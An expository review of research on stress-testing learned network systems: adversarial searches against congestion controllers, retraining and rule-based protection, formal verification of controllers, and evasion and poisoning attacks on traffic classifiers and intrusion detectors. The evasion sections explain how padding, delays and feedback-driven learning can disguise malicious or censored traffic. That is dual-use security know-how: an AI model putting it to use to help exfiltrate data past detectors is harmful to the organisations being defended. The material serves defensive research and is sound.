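CCLab can also falsify one of the controller's measurements instead of changing the link. Chen and colleagues chose the minimum round-trip time, which a controller uses to estimate how much of the current delay comes from queueing. An adversary could shift this measurement by up to 5 or up to 50 per cent, and again had to keep the queueing delay from falling. Since a real attacker would rarely have such access, Chen and colleagues present the test as a diagnosis of how much a controller depends on the measurement.

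| Controller | Utilisation, correct reading | Up to 5% wrong | Up to 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

The order was similar on traces recorded in mobile networks, where Canopy lost 1 point under the larger error, Orca 4, BBR 7 and Vegas 11. BBR is sensitive to the error because it calculates how much data to keep in flight from its estimates of bandwidth and minimum round-trip time. The constraint on delay didn't hold perfectly for Vegas, whose queues became slightly shorter, so part of its drop may come from the trade-off with delay.

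The results with random errors show why the constraint is needed. On the mobile traces, random errors reduced BBR's utilisation to 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent under the adversary. But they also cut its queueing delay from 29 to 16 milliseconds, while the delay stayed at about 30 milliseconds under the adversary.

This test is weak evidence about hand-written controllers as a group. A controller that relies on packet loss makes little or no use of the corrupted reading, so it would probably have performed best. Chen and colleagues excluded such controllers because the comparison would have been meaningless.

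### Testing the code that people run

*AdvNet* gives the best picture of how fragile established congestion controllers are, though its main comparison includes no learned ones. It tests 27 implementations in the Linux kernel, including versions that use two network paths at once. Each test trace is a series of intervals lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, with a bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a delay between 5 and 100 milliseconds. A genetic algorithm then searches for more damaging traces by combining parts of the most damaging ones in a population and making random changes.

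Results from running real code are noisy because small differences in timing can change the outcome of a run. The trace with the highest score out of several hundred has often scored well by chance, so *AdvNet* uses the last tenth of its time to repeat the 25 best traces, dropping the weaker half after each round until five or fewer remain.

The way a tester describes a link also affects what the search can find. When the developers kept the same controller and search algorithm but described the link as a list of moments at which it could send one packet, as an earlier tool had done, the largest gap they found between BBR and the available bandwidth dropped from 79 to 14 per cent.

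For the main comparison, the program searched for traces on which each of 17 single-path controllers did worse than each of the other 16. It ran 544 searches, half with throughput as the only goal and half with throughput and delay weighted equally. It found such a trace in 448 of them (82 per cent), and every controller had at least one serious weakness. The results depended heavily on which controller was used as the reference. With the balanced goal, only six of the 16 references exposed a large gap in BBR, so an engineer who compared BBR with one rival could easily have missed it.

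LP, the most fragile controller in CCLab's bandwidth test, was among the most robust in *AdvNet* when only throughput counted. The two studies, which share two researchers, measure robustness differently. CCLab compares LP with its own performance on random traces, while *AdvNet* compares it with another controller on the same trace and varies the delay as well as the bandwidth. Because LP ranks so differently in the two studies, neither ranking can support a general claim about which kind of design is safer.

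Some of the failures were caused by faults in Linux, not in any congestion-control algorithm. In one case, the trace held the delay high for about a second and then lowered it abruptly, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender treated a packet as lost and sent it again. After the original and then the copy arrived, the receiver failed to update its record of received packets, so it kept requesting a packet it already had until the connection timed out. BBR triggered the fault because it spaces out its packets instead of sending them in bursts. The search did not find this fault in a newer kernel.

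In the other case, a connection ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds and then dropped to sending one packet at a time for the rest of the test. A BBR maintainer confirmed the problem. A simulation of the algorithm alone or a 30-second test would miss faults like these.

The program can also compare two versions of the same controller. Google released version 3 of BBR to improve on earlier versions, but on some traces version 1 achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3. On one trace where BBR shared a link with Cubic, Cubic got 12 times the throughput of BBR version 1, but BBR version 3 got 11.6 times the throughput of Cubic. The same kind of test would suit learned controllers, because every retraining produces a new version, and nobody can tell from the code how it differs from the last.

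### A learned controller that fails where BBR does not

A study of a third learned controller, Sage, suggests that Orca and Canopy are not representative of learned controllers in general. Sage learned from recordings of many hand-written controllers. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) ran Sage alongside BBR, Cubic and NewReno in four separate emulators and changed the link in all four at the same moment. Their program, ReGuard, searched for traces that widened the gap between Sage's score and the best score among the other three, where the score combined delivery rate, delay and packet loss.

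Sage fell short of the best hand-written controller by 1.7 per cent on average on recorded internet paths and mobile traces, but by 63.8 per cent on the traces that ReGuard found. The gap was already 40.7 per cent under random conditions, so a simple test without any search would have revealed the weakness.

Sage recovered slowly. In one test, the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. It took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier window, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite in Orca, which adapted quickly.

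BBR's speed may also have had a drawback. In the first second after the drop, its window averaged 1,097 packets. If the link was still at 5 Mbps, that much data would have taken around two and a half seconds to send, and any other traffic on the link would have waited behind it. The experiment scored each controller on its own link, and Hè and colleagues leave fairness between flows for later work.

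ReGuard also searched in only one direction, for traces on which Sage does badly and at least one of three rivals does well. It could pick a different rival for each trace, whereas an operator has to choose one controller in advance. Nobody searched for traces on which BBR does badly and Sage does well, but *AdvNet*'s results for BBR suggest that such a search could find large gaps too. Of these three studies from 2026, only CCLab ran the same search against both kinds of controller. It found that the learned ones had a modest lead in utilisation, for one family of designs.

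### Video streaming and failures that nobody could care about

Hè and colleagues also tested Pensieve, a player that uses a neural network to choose the quality of each video segment. They compared it with a program that was given the bandwidth of each download in advance and tried every possible sequence of choices for the next few segments. No real player has this information, so it could account for part of any performance gap between the two.

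The viewer's score rises with the bitrate and falls with every second of freezing and every change in quality. On the traces ReGuard found, the gap was about 5,600 times as large as on recorded traces. But some of those traces contain bandwidths as low as 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, a four-second segment would take 20 minutes to download at the lowest quality and almost five hours at the highest. Pensieve once requested the highest quality at that bandwidth, which is clearly a mistake, but any viewer would have left long before the choice made a difference. The admissible set allowed nearly unusable links, so the gap includes harm that was mathematically avoidable but irrelevant in practice.

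In one such trace, when bandwidth was scarce, Pensieve chose bitrates of at least 1,200 kilobits per second for 10.4 per cent of the segments, while the reference did so for 0.04 per cent. Pensieve kept doing this after several slow downloads in a row, so it had the information it needed to choose lower bitrates. Hè and colleagues wrote rules that use only what Pensieve itself observes, and these removed 85 per cent of the gap, so most of the gap did not depend on knowing the future.

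### Training on the bad conditions

Once a search has found conditions that defeat a learned system, the obvious next step is to train the system on them. Xia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the selection needs some care. Standard training draws network conditions at random from a wide range, and the resulting controllers often did worse than hand-written ones in a large share of those conditions. Their system, Genet, uses curriculum learning, which chooses what to practise next according to what the model can do so far:

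1. Train the model for ten rounds on the current mix of conditions.
2. Search for the settings, such as the range of bandwidth and how often it changes, under which the model falls furthest behind a hand-written algorithm.
3. Add those settings to the mix, so that they supply 30 per cent of the next training conditions.
4. Repeat, with a new search each time because the model has changed.

Genet measures how far a model falls behind a hand-written algorithm rather than the optimum, because a large gap to the optimum may only mean that the conditions are too hard for training to help. In one example, a video model was far from the optimum on a set of traces with frequent small fluctuations and somewhat closer on a set with rare large ones. Training on the first set barely improved the model on that set and made it worse on the second, while training on the second set improved it on both.

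Genet raised the reward by 8 to 25 per cent for video streaming and 14 to 24 per cent for congestion control, compared with standard training. It also did better than training on traces chosen by Gilad and colleagues' method, though Xia and colleagues used their own version of that method and their own synthetic traces for the comparison.

Xia and colleagues then tried their models on five real network paths. The models beat the alternatives in all but two cases. On one path, the bandwidth was so high that every video player chose the best quality. On another, the congestion controller did worse than its rivals because the queue was deeper than any in its training. The hand-written algorithm that guides the search can also cause it to miss useful training conditions. Cubic slows down when packets are lost at random, so a search guided by Cubic rarely selects lossy links, even if the learned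 controller could improve a lot there. Xia and colleagues say that Genet doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary.

In CCLab's retraining experiment, Chen and colleagues continued training Orca on a mix of traces, 20 per cent of which were adversarial. On the adversarial trace, utilisation rose from 85.49 to 91.66 per cent and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Performance elsewhere changed little, except that delay on one set of ordinary traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

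The share of adversarial traces turned out to matter enormously.

| Adversarial share of training | Utilisation, random traces | Utilisation, adversarial trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

(For the 20 per cent mix, the paper's main results give 94.7 per cent on random traces instead of 90.8.)

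Training Orca with 10 per cent adversarial traces made it worse on both kinds of trace, and training it only on adversarial traces made it far worse, even on adversarial ones. The results are so erratic that it is hard to tell how much of the success at 20 per cent would be repeated in a second attempt. Chen and colleagues also chose the 20 per cent share using the same kinds of test that they then reported.

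More importantly, they tested the retrained Orca on the trace that had defeated the original, and they report no new search for traces that defeat the retrained version. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Orca learned to handle rapidly changing bandwidth or learned to handle only that trace and acquired a different weakness.

Hè and colleagues did run fresh searches, though they protected their controllers in a different way. Retraining went badly in their tests, and for Sage it increased the gap on normal traffic by a factor of up to about 15. They continued Sage's training on recordings of its own behaviour on the difficult traces. These recordings contain many failures and few successes, so a better retraining method might do less damage.

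ReGuard leaves the neural network unchanged and adds simple rules that correct its decisions in risky situations. It derives the rules by comparing Sage's decisions at each moment with those of the best hand-written controller on the same trace. For example, if packet loss has just surged but the round-trip time is low and the delivery rate has dropped into its lowest tenth, Sage has probably overreacted, so a rule makes it send a little faster. Sage can check the rules and still meet its deadline of one decision every 10 milliseconds.

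After each round, the program searched again for the conditions under which the protected controller performed worst, then derived a new set of rules from everything it had found so far.

| Search against | Average gap found, Sage |
|---|---|
| Sage alone | 63.8% |
| Sage after one round | 15.3% |
| Sage after two rounds | 3.8% |
| Sage after three rounds | 3.8% |

This is much stronger evidence than a better score on an old trace. The gap on normal traffic also shrank by a third after the first round. But every round used the same search method and the same three rivals, and a different search could find weaknesses that this one misses. Hè and colleagues prove that their result comes close to the true worst case if the search and the reference are both nearly optimal, but they cannot check either condition for Sage. The rules quoted for Sage also all make it send faster. This recovers wasted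 capacity on an otherwise empty link, but could take capacity from other people on a shared one. The tests included no other traffic, so they could not have shown this.

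## Attacks on traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors

A search program may find a weakness that never shows up in use. A weakness is more likely to show up when somebody gains from the error. For example, a thief wants stolen files to pass for a software update, an app maker wants to escape an operator's speed limits, and a person living under censorship wants a blocked service to look like a permitted one. Researchers call all three "attackers", whatever their aims.

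Evasion means changing traffic so that a trained model gives it the wrong label. Poisoning means changing the data that the model learns from. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that trains the model to give a chosen output when the input contains a chosen pattern, and to behave normally otherwise. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) presents backdoors that work when the attacker alters only a small share of the training data and none of the labels. It also notes that network data is often very hard to poison because its fields constrain one another.

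### Changing numbers and changing traffic

Most traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors read features, such as the number of packets or their average size, that other software computes from the traffic. Researchers can therefore attack a model by editing the features, or by editing the traffic and letting the software compute new features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) points out that most research on intrusion detectors edits the features, which an outsider normally cannot reach.

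A toy detector shows the difference. Its score is the mean packet size divided by 100 plus the number of packets divided by 5, and it raises an alarm if the score is above 7.5. A thief wants to send 8,000 bytes.

| Flow | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | Yes |
| Mean size edited on paper | 10 | 8,000 | 500 | 7 | No |
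| Same data in smaller packets | 16 | 8,000 | 500 | 8.2 | Yes |
| Less data | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 7 | No |

The edited feature values evade the detector, but no packet sequence can have them, because ten packets with a mean size of 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes, not 8,000. The thief could send only 5,000 bytes without raising an alarm, but would then steal only part of the file.

The thief cannot evade this detector while sending the whole file in one flow. With n packets, the mean packet size is at least 8,000/n, so the score is at least 80/n + n/5. This bound is lowest at n = 20, where it equals 8. Padding adds bytes and raises the score. A researcher who edited the features would report a serious weakness that this thief cannot use.

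*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions that a simulated change must meet to stand in for a real one. The attacker must be able to make the change, every value that depends on the changed one must be updated, and the result must stay within the protocol's limits, such as the maximum packet size. The attack must also still work after the change. Padding does not damage a stolen file, but editing the text of a malicious database command will probably break it. The attacker cannot control some features, including the size and timing of the victim's replies.

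The random forest mentioned at the start lost most of its accuracy after tiny changes to its input features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which reports this result, notes that such changes may not correspond to feasible changes to packets.

*Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) added a small precomputed pattern to live traffic and sharply lowered the performance of several neural networks. In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar (2022) changed real traffic to attack two detectors under three assumptions about the attacker's access. The average success rate was 99 per cent with full access to the model, 85 per cent without it and 70 per cent under tighter restrictions.

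### A threat model as a form to fill in

The same method had success rates of 99 and 70 per cent, which is why a result needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to have. A threat model can be written as answers to five questions. The answers below describe an invented thief who is copying files out of a law firm.

| Question | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | The outcome, not the model's error | Two gigabytes out of the building before anyone reacts |
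| What does the attacker know? | Features, training data, type of model, other checks in the system | That the firm's detector uses packet sizes and timing, but no details |
| What can the attacker change? | Which packets, how, and within what limits | Traffic sent by one infected laptop |
| What can the attacker observe? | Scores, labels, blocked connections or nothing, and how soon | Whether the connection stays open |
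| What does the attacker pay? | Attempts, time, skill, money, a slower attack, the risk of discovery | Two weeks of work, and the loss of the laptop if an analyst notices |

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, want researchers to answer such questions for every part of a system, not only the model. They also advise against the usual labels, such as "white-box" and "black-box", because among the papers they reviewed, one used "grey-box" for the same attacker knowledge that another called "white-box".

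The attacker's effort is the hardest field to fill in. The same paper analyses a 2021 contest in which entrants altered phishing pages (fake login pages) to fool seven detectors. The winners, a pair of researchers, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a competitor working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners' attack probably took more work despite using fewer queries, although they spent part of the 42 days waiting to see what their rivals did.

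### Disguising the start of a connection

Some classifiers decide after a connection's first few packets, because storing more for every connection takes a lot of memory. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested how well a program can disguise those packets. In their censorship scenario, the user controls one end of an encrypted tunnel, a cooperating relay is at the other end, and the censor's classifier monitors the traffic between them.

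The program could only pad and delay packets, adding at most 30 per cent more bytes and 50 per cent more time. It could not add, remove, split or reorder packets. Wu and colleagues trained the program against their own classifier, using different flows from the same collections, and it received no feedback from the censor's classifier. A disguise succeeded only if the censor's classifier classified the flow as one particular permitted application.

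The four classifiers all had a macro-F1 above 92 per cent on unaltered traffic. The table gives the average share of successful disguises.

| Method | VPN traffic, 5 classes | Mobile apps, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding and delay | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| NetGuise, deciding packet by packet | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| NetGuise, seeing all 30 packets in advance | 82.0% | 81.8% |

In a live connection, each side waits for the other's replies, so nobody can collect all thirty packets before sending the first. Wu and colleagues present the last row as an upper bound that a user could not achieve. Only the packet-by-packet figures describe a usable attack, and they range from substantial to almost nothing.

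The packet-by-packet version did better at the easier goal of getting any wrong label, succeeding on 56 per cent of VPN flows and 42 per cent of mobile flows. Any wrong label is enough for someone who only needs to avoid the label "blocked service". On the VPN traffic, the disguise added only 3 per cent more bytes but used nearly all of the allowed delay.

The attacker's training data also mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained the program on a different dataset and tested it on mobile traffic, its success rate fell from about 82 per cent to between 42 and 49 per cent, even with all thirty packets known in advance.

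They then changed the classifier. All the tests in the next table use the VPN collection, and the attacker again sees the thirty packets in advance.

| What the classifier reads | Macro-F1, ordinary traffic | Successful disguises |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30, without packet sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% |
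| First 30, directions only | 41.5% | 2.7% |

Reading more packets seems to offer the best trade-off, since it uses more memory and delays the decision but doesn't reduce accuracy. However, the 26.1 per cent applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and still disguises only the first thirty packets. A user who learned that the censor now reads a hundred would disguise a hundred, and nobody has measured how well that works.

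Removing the features that the attacker can change reduces accuracy. The program cannot alter a packet's direction, so a classifier that uses only packet directions is almost immune to it, but too inaccurate to be of much use. An attacker who could insert extra packets could also change the sequence of directions.

The remaining defence is adversarial training, which adds disguised flows to the training data with their correct labels. For this defence, Wu and colleagues did let the attacker respond, and both sides retrained in each of four rounds. The share of disguises that succeeded fell from 82.4 to 62.8 per cent after the first round and to 43.5 per cent after the fourth, with each round helping less than the one before. The success rate of a simpler attack, which adds a fixed pattern regardless of the traffic, fell from 18.4 to 8.2 per cent in one round. Testing only against that attack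 would have understated how often disguised flows could still evade detection.

In *NetGuise*, Wu and colleagues warn that retraining a classifier to catch disguised traffic may also make it block more of the legitimate traffic that the disguises resemble. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports better results for four pretrained traffic models, which kept a macro-F1 above 0.84 on altered bytes after training on altered examples. But those examples contained the same kind of alteration as the test data, which is the easiest case for this defence.

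### Learning from what gets blocked

*NetGuise* works without feedback, but the attacker in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets feedback only on whether test traffic gets through. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data, but has public recordings of ordinary traffic. A program called NetMasquerade learns from those recordings what normal packet sizes and delays look like. It then uses reinforcement learning to change a malicious flow in at most ten steps, with a penalty for changes that would stop the attack from working.

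The attack had a success rate above 96.65 per cent against six detectors in 80 scenarios. The detectors included one certified as robust against earlier attacks. A certificate covers only the changes specified in it, so a certified detector may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The result assumes that the detectors judge traffic by patterns such as size and delay, without inspecting the content. It also assumes that they drop malicious traffic without banning the sender, so the attacker can keep trying. A ban would take away the attacker's feedback, but Liu and colleagues defend the second assumption on the ground that many legitimate users may share one address and would all be cut off.

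Layered detection also makes feedback less useful to attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes Facebook's spam defence, in which one layer looks for automated behaviour, another for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for activity unlike that of ordinary users. Models judge the content itself only after these checks. The first layer stops rapid repeated queries, and blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

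A second layer for network traffic might compare a flow's packet sizes with the details an application reveals when it sets up encryption. *NetGuise* leaves those details unchanged, so a flow may resemble one application in its packet sizes and another in its encryption set-up. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a censor could use this mismatch, but did not test it.

Layering detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. Two detectors that each miss 20 per cent of attacks will together miss 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if the same disguise evades both. Each layer also adds false alarms and upkeep.

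### Six mobile-network models and an attacker who guesses

The "myopic" attacker in *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues) has even less information. This attacker has an ordinary 5G subscription and full control of their own phone, and knows some of the features a model probably uses but never sees its output. They aim to harm the network's operator, for instance by degrading a service promised to customers. The researchers rebuilt six published models from public data and tried a range of guesses on each.

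| Task of the model | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell active connections from background ones | Packets and bytes sent by six devices | Strong effect on three devices, slight on the other three |
| Predict signal quality from other measurements | Reported signal strength | Large loss of accuracy |
| Predict signal quality from past reports | One false report a minute | Errors build up over ten minutes |
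| Recognise how a radio signal is encoded | Random noise in the signal | Accuracy falls, more for a neural network than for a random forest |
| Divide transmission power among 20 devices | One device's reported position | Neighbours lose 3 to 20% of their transmission efficiency |
| Assign traffic to a share of the network | Day and hour | No effect |

The last model is immune because the features that decide its output come from inside the network, where subscribers cannot change them. Relying on these features did not reduce its accuracy, which remained perfect. That was not true of the VPN classifier in *NetGuise*, which got most of its information from packet sizes, which an attacker can change.

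Adversarial training and removing the attacked feature both worked for the second model, and each lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent or less. But the defenders had to guess correctly what the attacker would change. Distillation, a defence that trains a new model on an old one's outputs, gave the first model no protection.

The power model calculated a sensible allocation for a false position, so a more robust model would not have helped. The operator would instead have to verify where phones are, which takes equipment and time.

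These attacks targeted research prototypes, because operators do not open their own systems to such tests. The experimenters could also see which of their guesses did the most damage, which a real myopic attacker could not. The power attack made the attacker's phone only about 3 per cent more efficient, but its stated aim was to damage the operator.

### Retraining helps the defender and lets the attacker in

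Operators retrain detectors because traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether retraining also makes attacks less effective over time. They trained three kinds of detector on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained each one daily on a mix of new and earlier data, without any adversarial examples. The attacker knew everything about the first day's model and edited the features directly. The figures are for one of three attack methods, a repeated search along the model's gradients.

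| Detector | Attacks caught, no evasion | Same-day knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Linear model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

Old knowledge was clearly less useful to an attacker. The convolutional network's overall accuracy had dropped further, from 99.7 to 58.4 per cent, but it still caught 92 per cent of the attacks. The rest of the drop came from false alarms, because elShehaby and Matrawy had also altered the normal traffic. An intruder cannot control other people's traffic, so the share of attacks caught is the better measure of evasion.

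The linear model's complete recovery is surprising, because a linear model that has shifted slightly should still be vulnerable to much the same adversarial changes. One possible reason is that this dataset stages different attacks on different days, so one day's data may have altered the model far more than a day in an ordinary office would. The experiment covers only three days and does not include an attacker who updates their knowledge after each retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy add that retraining probably does nothing against blind padding, which does not depend on knowledge of the model.

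A model retrained on fresh traffic also learns from whatever the attacker sends. In the first 5G test, the attacker had six devices, about 5 per cent of the machines on the network. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues retrained the model on data that included these devices' altered flows, and performance for everyone began to suffer once at least half of the devices' flows were altered. The attacker needed no access to the training database, since the operator collected the poisoned data itself. An operator who retrains daily therefore needs some way to check new data, which makes retraining less appealing as a low-effort defence.

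### Would real attackers go to this trouble?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients, because they run a business and use the cheapest method that works. They examined a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages from images. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and they looked through about half of these to find 100 that might have been built to fool a model. Those pages used tricks such as blurred or cropped logos and altered company names. They also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks, not calculating the best change to an input.

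elShehaby and Matrawy add reasons specific to networks. An outsider seldom knows the features and normally gets no answer from a detector. Looking for published attacks that avoid these obstacles, they found three promising routes, each with a catch. Blind padding can make an attack easier to spot, clues such as response times vary with network load, and one attack that used a substitute model needed half of the target's training data. They fear that unrealistic research leads operators to pay for defences they don't need.

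The phishing evidence, however, includes only pages about which the detector was unsure. It would therefore miss a well-optimised attack, which would leave the detector confident and wrong. The evidence also covers web pages from a single month of 2022, not network traffic.

Those who take the threat seriously reply that such attacks could still come, even though nobody has seen one yet. Zolbayar wrote that deploying detectors without defences "may (and arguably likely will) lead to future compromises". Newer programs strengthen this argument by reducing the skill an attack requires. NetMasquerade requires only feedback on what gets blocked, NetGuise requires no feedback and computes a disguise in about a millisecond, and both teams have published their code. These programs reduce the difficulty that the head of AI at Sophos thought decisive. However, a research prototype is still some way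 from a dependable criminal tool, and NetGuise requires a relay on the far side of the classifier.

The two sides disagree more about how much effort these attacks take compared with the alternatives than about whether they are possible. In the *NetGuise* tests, random padding almost never produced the intended disguise, so the sophisticated method is useful for that goal. But a thief who can upload the files to a popular cloud service doesn't need it. It makes sense for an operator to test such simple routes first and spend money on adversarial training only once they are closed.

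How much an attacker learns also depends on how the operator uses the detector. If it only alerts an analyst, an outsider learns little from each attempt, and the sceptics' argument about missing feedback holds. But an attacker learns something from every connection the detector blocks automatically, so an operator who uses it that way should test it against an attacker who can try again.

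## Proving that a learned controller keeps to a rule

The search programs described earlier can find a controller's faults, but failing to find any does not show that none exist. A proof can cover every input in a chosen set, even an infinite one.

To prove that a learned controller keeps to a rule, an engineer must first write the rule as a property. A property consists of a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a range in which the output must then lie. For a congestion controller, a property might be "if queueing delay is high, do not enlarge the window", with "high" defined numerically, such as 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A certificate is a proof that every input meeting the precondition gives an output in the required range.

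### Interval propagation by hand

Orca, one of the learned controllers in the stress tests above, works on two levels. Cubic adjusts the window continuously as acknowledgements arrive. At regular intervals, a neural network reads the throughput, loss, delay and a few other measurements, and outputs a number a between −1 and 1. Orca then sets

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window.

The network can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter or enlarge it up to four times, and a = 0 leaves it alone.

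Suppose the whole network were one formula with two inputs, where x is close to 1 when the queue is nearly empty and y is a scaled measure of packet loss:

a = 0.8x − 0.5y + 0.1

The precondition is that x lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and y between 0 and 0.2. Because a rises with x and falls with loss, y, its smallest value comes from the smallest x and the largest y, and is 0.64 − 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.64. Its largest value comes from the largest x and the smallest y, and is 0.80 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.90. The multiplier then lies between 2^1.28, about 2.4, and 2^1.80, about 3.5. These two calculations prove that the model never shrinks Cubic's window under these conditions, since the multiplier is always above 1.

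The proof compares the new window with Cubic's suggestion, not with the previous window. If the previous window was 100 packets and Cubic suggests 30 after several losses, a multiplier of 2.4 gives a new window of about 73. A rule about how the window changes from one step to the next must also account for Cubic's suggestion.

Real networks have several layers, and interval propagation repeats the calculation for each neuron in each layer. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, so a range of −0.3 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5. The method's weakness is that it treats each neuron's range as independent, even though all the neurons depend on the same input.

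For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, and let two neurons compute x + 0.2 and x. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second from the first, so its output a is always 0.2, and the property "a is never negative" is true. But the ranges of the two neurons are 0.2 to 1.2 and 0 to 1, and subtracting them gives −0.8 to 1.2. The lower end would require x to be 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. Overstating the range in this way is called over-approximation, and here it prevents a proof that a is never negative.

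Splitting the range of x into pieces and checking each separately helps. The last column adds another layer, with a neuron b computed the same way as a.

| Equal pieces of x | Computed range of a (true value 0.2) | Computed range of a − 0.5b (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 to 1.2 | −1.4 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.2 |

Dividing the input range into five pieces is enough to prove that *a* is never negative, but adding one more layer raises the number to fifteen. Adding inputs raises it further, since dividing each of ten inputs into five pieces produces nearly ten million combinations.

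The computed range contains every real output, so a certificate obtained this way is sound. Certification can fail because the controller breaks the rule or just because the range is too loose.

### Checking a finished controller

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, avoided this ambiguity with an exact solver. Their tool, whiRL, searches for an input that makes a trained network break the rule. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the solver can work through the combinations of these two cases without loosening any range. The number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Aurora, the congestion controller they checked, has only 48 neurons but 2^48 combinations, most of which the solver has to rule out without examining each one.

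To check several decisions in a row, whiRL connects copies of the neural network, one per step. Each copy receives the previous copy's history of measurements, shifted by one place, plus one new measurement. The new measurement may take any value the engineer allows. A proof therefore covers every way the link could respond, but a counterexample may describe a response that no real link would give.

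| Rule for Aurora | Result |
|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No violation found in cycles of up to 10 steps |
| In excellent conditions, eventually speed up | Broken by a cycle of 2 steps |
| If at least half the packets are lost and delay is minimal, slow down now | Broken in 1 step |
| If that continues, eventually slow down | No violation in cycles of up to 8 steps; no answer for 9 or 10 |

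In the second case, Aurora slowed to its minimum rate and stayed there, although no packets were lost and the queue was empty. The solver took seconds to check the last rule for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight. For nine steps, it had no answer after 24 hours.

Pensieve, the learned video player, was similarly lopsided. On a good connection, whiRL found videos of up to 36 seconds in which Pensieve chose the lowest quality for every segment after the first. On a poor connection, it found no video of that length in which Pensieve kept choosing higher quality. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward, which penalises freezing heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare bandwidth. More training did not obviously help. Aurora kept two of its four rules from the first of seven training episodes onwards but never learned to keep the other two.

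Eliyahu and colleagues found these failures in modified systems. The solver could not handle Aurora's original neurons, so the team replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network, which then earned rewards similar to the original's. They also describe their thresholds as fairly ad hoc. "Excellent conditions" meant, among other things, a delay within 1 per cent of the minimum, and a controller that passes at 1 per cent might fail at 2 per cent.

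A proof that covers eight steps also doesn't show that the rule holds at the ninth. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended whiRL with several techniques, including k-induction, which it applied to Aurora and Pensieve. In k-induction, the solver tries to prove that the rule holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next one. If it can prove both, the rule holds for runs of any length.

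### Canopy: making the proof part of training

A counterexample shows that a controller is faulty, but retraining may produce another faulty controller. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) therefore built the verifier into the training of Orca. Their later paper, *Canopy*, describes the same combination of learning and formal reasoning under a new name. The figures here are from the 2024 version.

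They wrote two properties:

- **Performance.** If all recent readings of queueing delay are 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, the window must not grow. If all are 0.25 or less, it must not shrink.
- **Robustness.** If the delay reading is wrong by up to 5 per cent, the window must change by no more than 1 per cent.

At each training step, the verifier cuts the range of delays into five pieces, propagates each one through the network and compares the possible window changes with the permitted ones. The score is the share of the computed range that the rule permits. Suppose delay is high and the computed change runs from −6 to +2 packets. Only zero or below is allowed, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the low-delay half of the rule scores 1, the average is 0.875. The training reward is then

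0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the verifier's score,

which comes to 0.67 if Orca's usual reward is 0.6. A plain pass or fail would have given the high-delay half nothing until the whole range was at or below zero, so the network would have had no incentive to get closer. The score still has a blind spot of this kind. A range of +1 to +3 packets and a range of +50 to +60 both score zero.

When Yang and colleagues trained Orca on its usual reward alone, the verifier's score fell as the reward rose, because Orca was improving its average performance by moving away from the rule.

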